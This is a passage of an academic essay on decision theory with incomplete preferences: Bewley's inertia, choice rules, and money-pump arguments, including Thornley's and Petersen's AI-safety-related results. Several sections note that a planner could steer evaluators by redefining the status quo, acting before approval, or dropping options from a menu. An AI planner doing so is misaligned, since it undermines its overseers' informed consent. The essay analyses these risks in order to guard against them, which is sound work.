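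These theorems rely on partial completeness, which requires some comparisons from people who cannot make all of them. One such requirement is that, for every act, some probability distribution over the states must turn the act into a lottery at least as good as the act itself. People with gaps only in belief can satisfy this by picking the distribution in their set that favours the act most, while people with gaps only in taste can use the one distribution they have.

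People with both kinds of gap may fail it. Suppose an act leads to world B if an experiment succeeds and to world C if it fails. The chance of success lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and the weight w lies between 0.3 and 0.7 as before. At w = 0.7, B is worth 8.7 and C is worth 3.9, so a lottery at least as good as the act under every probability must give B a chance of at least 0.6. At w = 0.3, B is worth 4.3 and C is worth 9.1, so the same lottery would also have to give B a chance of at most 0.3, which is impossible.

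These evaluators are not obviously irrational. They are unsure how an experiment will turn out and unsure how to weigh two values, as most people facing an ambitious plan would be. The result of Ok and colleagues is best read as describing two simple cases, and a planner has no reason to expect its evaluators to fall into either.

### Sets of probability and utility pairs

A more general representation uses a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function. One act is better than another if it has the higher expected utility under every pair. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane gave axioms for this representation in 1995. Nau (2006) observes in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that this representation has an appealing interpretation as a panel of people, each with complete views about both facts and values, whose unanimous judgements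 make up the preference order.

The mathematics is harder, though, because such a set is typically not convex and may even consist of separate pieces. This makes hyperplane arguments difficult to apply, so Seidenfeld and colleagues used transfinite induction, which extends step-by-step proof to infinite sequences of steps.

An example shows why convexity fails. A pessimist and an optimist are judging two plans whose results depend on whether a new technology works. Both value the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, but they disagree about how likely the technology is to work and how much a middling outcome is worth. Plan X brings the middling outcome if the technology works. If it fails, X brings a 20% chance of the best outcome and an 80% chance of the worst. Plan Y brings an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst if the technology works, and the worst outcome if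 it fails.

| View | Chance that the technology works | Value of the middling outcome | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Optimist | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average belief, average taste | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The pessimist and the optimist both prefer X, but someone halfway between them on each question would prefer Y. Adding this compromise to the set would leave X and Y unranked.

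We could average their expected utilities instead. That preserves the preference for X, by 0.44 to 0.40, but the averaged function can no longer be separated into a belief and a taste. Under it, the technology has an even chance of working, and the middling outcome is worth 0.68 if the technology works and 0.32 if it fails, although the outcome is the same in both cases. A convex set would have to contain such averaged functions, which a set of belief-taste pairs excludes.

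Nau avoids the difficulty by first allowing hybrids and then removing them. Without completeness, and without requiring outcomes to have the same value in every state, preferences can be represented by a convex set of functions, some of which may be hybrids. Anscombe and Aumann had a further axiom, state-independence. Under this axiom, if a person prefers one lottery to another supposing that some event occurs, and rules out that event having zero probability, they must have the same preference supposing that any other event occurs.

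This axiom removes the hybrids when preferences are complete, but when preferences have gaps, it guarantees only that at least one function in the set is a genuine pair. This is because the axiom can carry a preference from one event to another only if the person has a preference given the first event. Nau found a stronger axiom under which the genuine pairs alone represent the preferences. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) has the same problem in a version of the theory with quantum outcomes, and also needs a stronger condition.

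Nau warns that choices alone cannot separate beliefs from tastes, even when preferences are complete. Someone who bets heavily on a reform's success may think success likely, or may have more use for the winnings if the reform succeeds. Both explanations can produce the same choices, even in a person who satisfies the state-independence axiom. Inferring beliefs from choices therefore requires assuming that outcomes are worth the same in every state, and no choice can test that assumption. A planner that sorted its evaluators' gaps into belief and taste from their choices would be relying on it.

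*Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (Galaabaatar and Karni, 2013) gave two sets of axioms for representations with many probabilities and many utilities. Karni and Vierø use a form that pairs every probability distribution in one set with every utility function in another. In the example, this pairing would add a person who thinks the technology will probably work (0.8) but puts little value on the middling outcome (0.2). That person prefers Y, by 0.64 to 0.20, so X and Y become incomparable. Nau remarked in 2006 that this form lacked a compelling basis in axioms, although it arises naturally when people assess beliefs and values separately. Bewley's model is the special case with one utility function.

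According to *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019), Galaabaatar and Karni's theorem applies to finitely many outcomes, while the result of Ok and colleagues allows any compact metric space of outcomes. In *Expected Utility in Savage's Framework without the Completeness Axiom*, Borie uses Leonard Savage's older framework, which does not use lotteries with known odds. He obtains a representation with many probabilities and many utilities that is more flexible about outcomes.

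Karni and Vierø also propose a way to measure the two kinds of gap separately. For belief, they compare a bet on an event with a lottery for the same prizes at known odds, and record the range of odds at which the person cannot rank the two. If the representation combines every probability with every utility function, this range runs from the lowest to the highest probability of the event, whatever the prizes. For the reform, its width would be 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. For taste, they record the range of sure payments that the person cannot rank against a lottery with known odds. Because the odds are known, only indecision about values can widen this range.

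### Which model fits a world nobody has seen

Learning the facts closes gaps in belief. If a trial raised the lowest credible chance of the reform's success from 0.3 to 0.4, the reform would be worth at least 0.4, and even evaluators who follow inertia would adopt it. Such a trial can't settle the comparison between B and the status quo in the running example, because the evaluators already agree about every score. A set of utility functions is the right model for those evaluators. If they are also unsure what a new world would be like, the model needs a set of probabilities too.

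A defender of Bewley's model could reply that every gap in taste is really a gap in belief. Gilboa and colleagues point out that one can always be translated into the other in principle, and that the translation is sometimes natural. For example, a person hiring a car may be unable to choose between a small one that is easy to park and a larger one that is comfortable on long journeys, partly because they don't know how much time they will spend in traffic.

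The running example can be translated using the same numbers, because w·x + (1 − w)·y is also the expected value of a bet that yields x with probability w and y otherwise. World B becomes a bet that yields 12 if self-direction matters and 1 if freedom from suffering matters, where the probability that self-direction matters is between 0.3 and 0.7. The driver will find out about the traffic, but it is hard to say what the evaluators could observe that would tell them which state they are in, though someone who believes in discoverable moral facts may disagree. The translation therefore keeps the mathematics but loses the practical advantage of a gap in belief, which is that evidence can close it.

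People may be unable to rank a novel world like B partly because they are unsure what living there would feel like. They could learn something about this from a small voluntary community. A planner would do well to offer such evidence before concluding that no ranking exists.

The choice between the two more general representations depends on who the evaluators are. For a single person who judges facts and values separately, it makes sense to combine every probability with every utility function. For a panel whose members have their own settled views, it is more accurate to use a set of pairs, each matching a member's probability with that member's utility function. Combining them freely would add views that no member holds, which could block plans that the whole panel supports.

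### Who decides what counts as the status quo

Inertia has the awkward consequence that a choice can depend on which option is the status quo. Suppose a law already on the books will bring in the reform next month unless the evaluators repeal it. The options and probabilities are the same as before, but the reform is now the status quo. Repeal is worth 0, which does not beat the reform at every probability, so the evaluators keep the reform they would otherwise have refused. An adviser who wanted the reform might get it by presenting it as already under way.

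Whether the evaluators accept two plans can also depend on whether the planner offers them together or one at a time. Suppose a second plan loses 6 if the reform would succeed and gains 7 if it would fail. Its expected value runs from 3.1 at p = 0.3 down to −0.8 at p = 0.6, so the evaluators refuse it, as they refuse the reform. But the two together pay 4 if the reform succeeds and 1 if it fails, which is better than the status quo in either case, so the evaluators accept them as a package.

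The central problem in the published version of Bewley's paper, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), is to make inertia precise and to defend its rationality. Bewley makes it precise in three different ways.

One defence is that the status quo matters only where the evaluators' preferences have a gap. If they definitely prefer one option to another, they will not end up with the worse one when both are available, whichever is the status quo. Ortoleva makes a related point with a choice between a French restaurant, an Italian restaurant and pet food. Even if pet food is the status quo, it is so clearly worse than both restaurants that it should not affect the choice between them. Where there is a gap, nobody can show the evaluators that keeping the status quo is a mistake. Gilboa and colleagues count a choice as subjectively rational when others cannot convince the person that it is wrong.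 Refusing the reform passes that test, but adopting it would too, so this shows only that inertia is permissible.

A positive reason to stay with the status quo has to come from somewhere else. Ortoleva suggests familiarity, since people may worry less about making a mistake if they stay with what they know. A criminal court acquits unless the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which Gilboa and colleagues compare to filling the gaps in an incomplete order with a default. Civil courts have no obvious default, so they need some other way to reach a ruling. Criminal courts can justify their default because most people think it worse to convict the innocent than to acquit the guilty. An evaluator who favours the status quo needs a comparable reason, beyond the fact that it is what happens if we do nothing.

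There are such reasons to stay in present society rather than move to world B. People know what present society is like, and staying for now usually keeps the option of moving later. Neither reason supports keeping an untried reform merely because a law has scheduled it. Inertia is not the same as caution, because it favors the status quo even when the status quo is a gamble. Ortoleva cites an experiment by Roca and colleagues (2006) in which people given a bet with unknown odds tended to keep it, even when they could exchange it for one with known odds.

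Evaluators who define the status quo as what will happen if nobody acts have some protection against a persuasive description, because rewording cannot change what will happen. They have less protection against a planner that can change the facts by starting work before it asks for approval. To guard against that, they could fix the status quo before the planner takes any step and count its preparations as departures from the status quo. To address the packaging problem, the planner should present combinations of plans as options in their own right, because evaluators who see only single plans may reject a package that is better than the status quo at every probability they take seriously.

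## What different choice rules permit when the utilities disagree

A set of utility functions shows which options the evaluators prefer to others, but this often doesn't determine what a planner should do. The planner also needs a choice rule, which selects the permissible options from a menu. Bewley's inertia is one such rule. Statisticians and philosophers have proposed several others, mostly for sets of probabilities, though the definitions also apply to sets of utility functions. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares six of them on a small numerical problem. In the running example, the five rules considered here agree that the planner should not stay with S, but they agree on little else.

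### Five rules applied to the four options

An option is maximal if the evaluators strictly prefer no other option on the menu to it. They prefer A to S, so S is not maximal. They have no preference among A, B and C, so maximality permits all three.

An option p is E-admissible if at least one utility function ranks it at least as high as everything else on the menu. In symbols, there is some u in U for which

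E(u; p) ≥ E(u; q) for every available q.

B beats A at weights above 5/11, and C beats A at weights below 7/13. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the new worlds beats A at every weight. C is best up to w = 0.5 and B is best from there on, so E-admissibility permits only B and C.

The two definitions differ very little in wording. A is maximal because it beats B at some weights, such as 0.4, and beats C at others, such as 0.6. E-admissibility requires A to do at least as well as both at the same weight, which it doesn't do at any weight in the range.

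The next two rules give each option a number. Maximin finds the lowest value of E(u; p) across the set and picks the option for which this is highest. Minimax regret looks at shortfalls instead. The regret of p under u is

(the highest E(u; q) of any available q) − E(u; p),

and the rule picks the option whose largest regret across the set is smallest. In the example, the lowest values and largest regrets all occur at one end of the range of weights, so checking the two ends is enough.

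| Option | Lowest value | Regret at w = 0.3 | Regret at w = 0.7 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 5.0 | 9.1 − 5.0 = 4.1 | 8.7 − 5.0 = 3.7 | 4.1 |
| A | 6.0 | 9.1 − 6.0 = 3.1 | 8.7 − 6.0 = 2.7 | 3.1 |
| B | 4.3 | 9.1 − 4.3 = 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| C | 3.9 | 0 | 8.7 − 3.9 = 4.8 | 4.8 |

Both rules pick A, the familiar reform. Inertia also picks A when S is the status quo, because A is the only option that beats S at every weight. E-admissibility permits only the radical worlds, so it has no permitted option in common with inertia here.

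### Sen's case for maximal choice

The economist Amartya Sen defends maximality partly on practical grounds. People may have to choose even if they have not finished judging, which Sen (1997) calls "decisional inescapability" in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*.

Sen (2016) argues in *Reason and Justice* that reasoning about a choice can be complete without identifying an optimal option, meaning one at least as good as every other. The running example has no such option. Sen imagines a man, Ashraf, who can stop terrorists either from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh, where nobody would die, or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Ashraf may be unable to rank these two options however hard he thinks. He can still rule out many worse ones, and it would be reasonable for him to prevent either disaster.

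Sen reads the fable of Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks, in the same spirit. He prefers to think that the ass could not work out which stack was better, rather than that it was indifferent, as in the usual telling. It died waiting for a best option when either stack would have saved it. Sen calls some gaps in a ranking tentative, because more information or thought would close them, and others assertive, because they would survive any amount of reasoning. But even when a gap is tentative, advice to think longer does not settle what to do now.

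A planner is usually in a better position than the ass because it can often keep S or adopt A while the evaluators think. The comparison between A and S also resembles Sen's political examples. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft could both call for an end to slavery even though Sen imagines them disagreeing about the role of markets in the society that followed.

Maximality doesn't help in choosing among A, B and C, and Sen accepts that reasoning alone cannot settle such a choice. Someone who follows the rule might choose A one day and B the next without changing their mind. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a machine designed for complete preferences, because the person may reverse the choice when the same options come up again. The method of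 Drago and colleagues avoids that misreading, but standard techniques for using what it learns aim for a set of behaviours, none of which beats another on every objective, so somebody still has to pick one.

Maximality can also permit options that look clearly unwise. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays a penny for certain, plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The second bet is better only if the coin almost always lands the same way up, but maximality permits it because the coin might be that biased. In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, Bradley uses a case like this to argue that maximality is necessary for a rational choice but not sufficient. Similarly, a vegetarian who crosses the meat dishes off a menu has not said that the remaining dishes are equally good. On this view, the planner may discard S, but maximality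 alone does not show that choosing any of the other three would be rational.

### Levi's case for E-admissibility

Levi rejects maximality because it permits options that nobody with a settled view would choose. The evaluators would prefer either B or C to A whatever weight they adopted. He argues that we should never choose an option that no permissible ranking puts first, just as we should never judge a proposition true once we have ruled it out as impossible.

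If the evaluators were unsure about a hidden weight and assigned probabilities to the possible weights, the expected value of each option would equal its value at the average weight. That average also lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so A could not come first unless the evaluators were averse to risk in the value itself.

Levi also objects that maximality ignores relevant information. In Levi's example, one gamble gains $55 in one state of the world and loses $45 in the other, a second gamble has the same payoffs reversed, and a third option pays nothing. The probabilities are completely undetermined, so no two options are comparable and maximality permits all three. But the third option is never best, because both gambles are worth $5 at even odds and one of them is worth more at any other odds. If the gains were $45 and the losses $55, the third option would be best at even odds. The pairwise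 comparisons are the same in both versions, so maximality still permits all three options, whereas E-admissibility permits the third only in the second version.

We can reproduce this by raising A's scores from (6, 6) to (7, 7). A would still be incomparable with B and with C, so maximality would permit the same three options as before. But A would now be best at every weight between 6/13 and 6/11 (about 0.46 and 0.55), so E-admissibility would permit it too. The size of A's improvement seems like something that should matter to the planner, and on this point Levi has the stronger argument.

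A list of comparisons does not determine which options are E-admissible, however. The weights 0.3 and 0.7 alone represent the same preferences as the whole range, but the improved A is best at some weights in between and not at either end. Whether the rule permits A would therefore depend on which set the planner used. Levi imposes a convexity condition on sets of probabilities. A similar condition on the set of utility functions, requiring it to include their weighted averages, would remove the ambiguity.

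The philosopher Caspar Hare has defended much the same rule, which he calls prospectism. Prospectism permits an action exactly when it has the highest expected utility under some coherent completion of the person's preferences. Bales and colleagues, who trace the idea back to Paul Weirich and I. J. Good, reject prospectism for choices under uncertainty. When outcomes are certain, they find it very plausible that a rational person must choose a maximal option, as Sen holds.

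A appeals to a cautious planner because it improves on the status quo at every weight. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, does not take this into account, because it compares each option only with the best one available. A planner that followed the rule would have to reject A, an improvement that everyone accepts, in favor of a world that may be worse than the present one.

### A coin toss between B and C

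Now add a fifth option, M, the fair coin toss between B and C that the evaluators prefer to A. Its expected value is

½(1 + 11w) + ½(13 − 13w) = 7 − w,

which falls from 6.7 at w = 0.3 to 6.3 at w = 0.7. A is no longer maximal. Maximality now permits B, C and M. So does E-admissibility, since M ties with B and C at w = 0.5. Maximin switches from A to M because M's lowest value is 6.3, and minimax regret does the same because M's largest regret is only 2.4. M also beats S at every weight, so inertia allows a move to M as well as to A.

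The agreement between maximality and E-admissibility is no accident. Imagine a game in which an opponent names a weight and we reply with an option that beats A. We can always do so by at least half a point, because the better of B and C is never worth less than 6.5. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that, if we may randomise, we can do as well by moving first. Some single mixture must therefore beat A by at least half a point whatever weight the opponent names. In this case the mixture gives B a chance of 13/24 and C a chance of 11/24:

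13/24 × (1 + 11w) + 11/24 × (13 − 13w) = 156/24 = 6.5.

The terms in w cancel, so the mixture is worth 6.5 at every weight. More generally, if an option is not best at any weight and all mixtures are available, some mixture is worth more than that option at every weight, so the option is not maximal either.

The statistician Peter Walley proved this result for closed convex sets of probabilities. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues extend it to open sets when the menu consists of finitely many options and their mixtures. They give a counterexample with three gambles and a set that contains only part of its boundary, in which an option is maximal but not best under any probability in the set. This complication does not arise in the running example because its range of weights includes both ends.

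How much the result matters depends on whether mixtures are available. Walley thinks it reasonable to assume that they are. Levi regards cases where they are available as exceptional, and points out that if every mixture were always available, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. A machine can easily generate a random number, so M is technically available to the planner. The evaluators may still refuse to let chance decide between two radically different societies, and if they do, the rules differ in what they permit, as before. The evaluators may also deny that M is better than A.

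### Adding and removing options

Contraction consistency requires that an option permissible on a menu stay permissible when other options are removed. Bradley introduces it with a diner who orders chicken from a menu of chicken, steak and fish, then switches to steak on hearing that the fish has run out. Union consistency requires that an option permissible on each of two menus be permissible on the two combined. Under the all-or-nothing condition, if two options are both permissible and others are added to the menu, either both stay permissible or neither does. Independence, applied to choices, requires that mixing every option on a menu with the same lottery, in the same proportion, not change which are permissible.

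| Rule | Permits from S, A, B, C | Permits once M is added | Contraction | Union | All-or-nothing | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | A, B, C | B, C, M | yes | yes | no | yes |
| E-admissibility | B, C | B, C, M | yes | no | no | yes |
| Maximin | A | M | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Minimax regret | A | M | no | no | no | yes |

Maximality violates the all-or-nothing condition because adding M removes A but leaves B and C. Bradley doesn't consider this a fault. The faster of two cars may win a race between them, but the more manoeuvrable one may do better when there are more cars on the track. The condition makes sense only when a single standard determines the choice, which an evaluator with an unsettled weight lacks.

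E-admissibility also breaks union consistency, since A is permissible against B alone and against C alone but not against both together. Bradley prefers maximality partly for this reason. Levi accepts the result because choosing A over B commits the evaluators only to the view that A is best at some permissible weight.

Levi allows a second criterion to decide among E-admissible options, and suggests maximin as one possibility. In the example, maximin gives B, whose lowest value is 4.3, against 3.9 for C. But if C is removed, A and B are both E-admissible, and maximin gives A. The planner's choice therefore changes when it loses an option it was not going to choose, as happened with the diner.

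The same change has the opposite effect on minimax regret. With all four options available, it picks A. Without C, the largest regret is 2.7 for A and 1.7 for B, so it picks B. Without B, it picks C. A planner that wanted B could therefore manipulate the choice by leaving C off the list. Bradley nevertheless thinks the regret rule deserves further study. It rejects the bet on ten heads in a row, which maximality permits. Maximin even recommends that bet over the simple bet on heads, because of the guaranteed penny.

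Maximin ranks each option by a single number, its lowest value, so adding or removing options cannot affect how it ranks the others. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who defend maximin, count this as an advantage over Levi's approach. But maximin violates independence, because mixing two options equally with a third can reverse their ranking. Maximin ranks A above B, by 6 to 4.3. If we mix each of them half and half with C, the mixture containing B, which is M, has a lowest value of 6.3, while the mixture containing A has a lowest value of only 4.95, at w = 0.7.

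Maximin has the same packaging problem as inertia. In the first version of Levi's example, it rules out each gamble when the alternative is nothing, although the two gambles together gain $10 whatever happens. This worried Walley, who treats maximin as an optional way of choosing among maximal options. Levi replies that a person who expects both offers should consider them together. Evaluators can follow that advice only if the planner tells them what other offers to expect.

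Bales and colleagues call maximin absurdly extreme. They mean the version that compares worst possible outcomes, and they point out that the worst outcome may well be the same whatever we do. Comparing lowest expected values avoids this objection, because an unlikely disaster then counts only in proportion to its probability.

Inertia meets all four conditions if the status quo stays fixed (and is mixed along with everything else) and the rule permits every option that beats the status quo. But this version still permits A when the better option M is available, so it needs another rule to exclude A.

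### Doubling one utility function

Maximin and minimax regret also compare numbers across utility functions, so rescaling one function can change their advice even though it changes no preference. Suppose we represent the evaluators by the functions at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7 alone and double the first. The lowest values of A and B are then

A: min(12, 6) = 6, B: min(8.6, 8.7) = 8.6,

so maximin picks B instead of A. The regrets at w = 0.3 double too. The largest regret becomes 6.2 for A and 9.6 for B but stays at 4.8 for C, so minimax regret now picks C. The evaluators have not changed their minds about anything, yet one rule sends them to a world of freedom and suffering and the other to a world with almost no suffering and no freedom.

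Adding a constant to one function can also change which option maximin selects. If we add 3 to the function at w = 0.3, the lowest value of B is 7.3 and that of A is still 6. The constant doesn't affect regret, because it cancels when we subtract one value from another. Maximin therefore requires comparing levels of value across functions, while regret requires comparing only differences. Maximality, E-admissibility and inertia require neither, since they compare options under one function at a time.

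Two evaluators with separate utility functions may lack the common scale that the agreed scores provide in the example. One remedy is to rescale each function so that the worst option on the menu gets 0 and the best gets 1. Both rules would still pick A from the original four options, but the scale would depend on the menu, which the planner draws up.

To use maximin or regret, a planner must therefore ask the evaluators how a loss under one weighting compares with a loss under another. If they cannot say, maximality, E-admissibility and inertia remain. Given the same four options and range of weights, maximality permits A, B and C, E-admissibility permits only B and C, and inertia permits only A. The set of utility functions gives no reason to favour one of these rules over another, so the evaluators would have to choose on other grounds, such as how much they fear an irreversible mistake.

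## Thought experiments about sequences of trades

When choices come one after another, an agent with gaps in its preferences may make a series of swaps that each seem harmless but together leave it with something definitely worse than what it had at the start. Philosophers call such a series a money pump. The standard example involves preferences that run in a circle. In Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a new professor pays a dean $20 to swap one job contract for another, $20 to swap that one for a third, and $20 to swap the third for the first. The professor preferred the new contract each time, but ends up with the original contract and $60 less. Philosophers disagree about whether people whose preferences merely have gaps can also be money-pumped, and about whether this would make the gaps irrational.

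### From A to S in two swaps

Suppose an agent acts on the evaluators' preferences and holds A, the familiar reform. Someone offers to swap A for B. The evaluators prefer neither, so the agent may accept. Someone then offers to swap B for S. The evaluators again prefer neither, so the agent may accept again. It has now exchanged A for S, which is worse than A at every weight. A planner that wanted to undo the reform could exploit this by proposing B first, because the evaluators would never agree to replace A with S directly but might agree to each of the two swaps.

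The argument that the gaps are to blame needs three premises:

1. If an agent prefers neither of two options, it may choose either.
2. It is irrational to end up, knowingly, with something worse than what one could have kept for free, and preferences that permit this are at fault even if they do not force it.
3. Only the options still open matter to a choice. Options that the agent has already turned down do not count.

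An agent that follows inertia, and treats whatever it now holds as the status quo, rejects the first premise and refuses to swap A for B. Since it accepts only definite improvements, no series of swaps can leave it worse off. Maximality allows both swaps if the agent judges each offer separately. E-admissibility does too, but the first swap requires a weight of at least 5/11 and the second a weight of at most 4/11, so an agent that picked one weight and kept to it would never make both.

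### Gustafsson's longer pump

Gustafsson does not rest the case on these two swaps, because the agent may keep B after the first, and then the exploiter has merely traded B for A. But Gustafsson thinks that making both swaps is irrational, and that an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice. The second swap can't be irrational, because A is no longer available by then and the agent has no preference between B and S. So the first swap must be the irrational one. And since the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the agent does later, the first swap is irrational even if the agent keeps B. A rational agent with gaps therefore must not give up A for a later choice between B and S.

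This precaution protects the agent from the short pump but exposes it to a longer one. The table adapts Gustafsson's version to the running example. The agent starts with A and knows all four offers in advance. The fee lowers both scores by half a point.

| Offer | If the agent accepts, it gets | Value at w = 0.3 | Value at w = 0.7 | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minus the fee | 5.5 | 5.5 | offer 2 |
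| 2 | S | 5.0 | 5.0 | offer 3 |
| 3 | B | 4.3 | 8.7 | offer 4 |
| 4 | B minus the fee | 3.8 | 8.2 | it keeps A, worth 6.0 |

The agent reasons backwards from the end. At offer 4 it has no preference, so it might choose either option. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with B minus the fee, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything it prefers to B. Precaution requires it to accept offer 3. Offer 2 is then in effect a choice between S and B, and again the agent might choose either. So refusing offer 1 could leave it with S, which is worse than A minus the fee, and could not lead to anything it prefers to A minus the fee. Precaution requires it to accept offer 1. This time, the agent's principles compel it to pay the fee to keep A, though it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all four offers. If small payments never create a preference where the agent had none, an exploiter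 can add more rounds and take a large sum.

One of Gustafsson's ten premises for this argument is that preferences are irrational if they would force a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely, because nobody should count as rational merely through luck. This premise answers the objection that no one will ever receive such a peculiar set of offers.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz rejects the premise that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. His counterexample, which Gustafsson discusses, treats a person with gaps in their preferences as undecided between complete rankings. In the running example, each swap is defensible because it is right at one of the weights, the first at w = 0.5 and the second at w = 0.35, but making both swaps is wrong at both weights. Gustafsson replies that the person in this example looks at each trade in isolation, which is a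 poor way to choose, and that a ban on the whole sequence gives no guidance at any particular moment. The first reply is fair, but the second is weaker because a simple rule does supply such guidance.

### Never choose worse than what you turned down

The rule comes from Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which responds to a claim that AI safety researchers had repeated for about fifteen years. They claimed that certain theorems prove any agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. If the claim were true, an advanced agent would have reason to remove any gaps in its preferences.

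Thornley found that none of the theorems usually cited supports the claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem describe which preferences expected utility can represent, and neither is about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies but assumes complete preferences. That leaves money-pump arguments, which are not theorems because they depend on premises that may be false. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms of expected utility also assume completeness, so they depend on whether completeness itself can be defended.

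Under Thornley's rule, an agent never chooses an option if it has already turned down one it prefers. So after swapping A for B, it refuses S. In the longer pump, the agent can safely refuse every offer without taking precautions. By offer 4 it has turned down B, so it refuses B minus the fee and keeps A.

The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows what offers are coming and plans for them. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces two options, Y and Z. The rule could make it act against its preferences only by excluding Y as worse than A when Z is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would then also be worse than A. Turning down A could therefore lead only to options worse than A, so an agent that planned ahead would not have turned it down.

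Gustafsson considers a closely related rule, under which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required following this rule, but he doubts that it does. In his view, the only reason to reject B minus the fee at offer 4 was that B was available. B no longer is, so the missed chance of B is a sunk cost. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz takes a similar view of sticking to plans in general. He argues that nobody can exploit an agent that always carries out its plans, but that rationality does not require agents to do so, because it applies to each action locally.

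The objection that the rule honours sunk costs is not very strong here, because an agent that refuses B minus the fee gives up nothing that it prefers to what it keeps, whereas people who finish a bad film because they paid for the ticket give up a better evening. So the rule is at least permissible. Someone designing a machine needs no more than that, since the machine only has to be able to follow the rule.

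Gustafsson could still say that the preferences are at fault for leaving the loss permissible, but this second premise seems too strong. Someone torn between holidays in Rome and Lisbon may pay to change the booking and then pay again to change it back. They can avoid this loss by sticking with one booking, without working out which city is better. Evaluators can protect themselves in the same way if someone keeps a record of the options they have turned down and the planner never proposes anything definitely worse.

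### Petersen's theorem

Sami Petersen has proved a more general result. Under Petersen's rule, the agent looks at the plans still open to it and discards any that is worse than another. If several remain, it also discards any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. It may then follow any plan that is left. Petersen shows that such an agent never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain, however many choices it faces. The result also covers decisions that involve chance events. It holds even when the odds of an event depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, provided that the agent reasons backwards from the end.

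Petersen doesn't need full transitivity, only that no chain of options, each at least as good as the next, leads back to its starting point through a strict preference. In the two-swap example, the available plans end in A, B or S. The rule excludes S at the outset, leaving A and B, and still excludes S once the agent has B.

### Do the gaps survive?

Both rules avoid the loss, but an agent that follows them may act as if it had no gaps. An agent that has taken B over A will refuse S, even though the evaluators have no preference between B and S. Anyone who saw only this refusal would infer a weight above 4/11.

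An option with the same score on both counts was originally incomparable with B if that score lay between 4.3 and 8.7. After turning down A, the agent refuses to trade B for any such option scoring below 6, so it can choose either way only from 6 to 8.7. If it later turns down an option that scores 7 on both counts, the range shrinks to between 7 and 8.7. A long enough series of refusals could eliminate most of the range, in an order that depends on which offers arrived first.

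Petersen replies by distinguishing what an agent may choose from what it chose. If the agent knew about all the offers in advance, A and B were both acceptable from the start and S never was, and choosing B did not change that. In a new choice between A and B, the agent might take A, and it might still take A if B were made slightly better, which no single utility function predicts.

Petersen concedes that the rule can close a gap when an unexpected offer arrives, but proves a limit on how many gaps it can close. If we sort the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes, the agent may always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes.

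The proof assumes that options can be sorted into classes in this way, but the evaluators' options cannot. An option with scores of 9 and 9 definitely beats both A and B, so it would have to share a class with each of them, yet A and B are incomparable. Petersen's guarantee therefore suits an agent whose gaps have no limits better than it suits people who would give up B for something good enough.

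### An agreement to fill the gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that capable agents will deliberately fill the gaps in their preferences. They treat an agent with gaps as a group of subagents, each with a complete ranking, that makes only the changes no subagent opposes. Such a group avoids losses but can miss gains, and its members would do better to make a contract in advance.

The running example contains such a case. The agent holds A and knows that tomorrow it will be offered either B or C, with equal probability. One subagent has a weight of 0.3 and the other a weight of 0.7. If they wait, the first will veto B, the second will veto C, and they will keep A. But both prefer an even chance of B or C to keeping A, so both should agree today to accept whichever offer comes. The agent will then act as if it preferred both B and C to A, as an agent with a single weight of 0.5 would.

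A person with gaps in their preferences has the same reason to commit, even without subagents. The commitment is easy to carry out because, when B is offered, the person does not prefer A and so isn't tempted to back out. Thornley's rule is easy to follow for the same reason.

Petersen answers that an agent following the proposed rule already does as well as it can by its own standards, so no contract could improve on it. That is correct, but it doesn't fully address the point. The agent has four policies: accept either offer, accept only B, accept only C, or accept neither. Petersen's rule excludes only the last. Each of the other three is best at some weight: accepting only C below 5/11, accepting either from 5/11 to 7/13, and accepting only B above 7/13. As Petersen says, the agent isn't required to adopt any particular weight, but whichever of these policies it follows, it will act as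 if it had one. The minimax argument that linked maximality with E-admissibility implies the same whenever the agent can also choose between its policies at random.

The contract depends on the agent knowing roughly how likely each offer is and preferring an even chance of B or C to A. Some philosophers reject that preference on the basis of one-shot gambles. The subagents that sign the contract agree only on a policy, and the one with a weight of 0.3 still ranks B below A.

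### A faulty rule or a missing ranking

A money pump tests preferences together with a rule for choosing. The evaluators' preferences lead to a loss if the agent accepts any swap it has no preference against and forgets what it gave up. The same preferences lead to no loss if the agent follows inertia, Thornley's rule or Petersen's rule instead. The money pump is useful to a planner's designers because it shows that the forgetful rule is exploitable.

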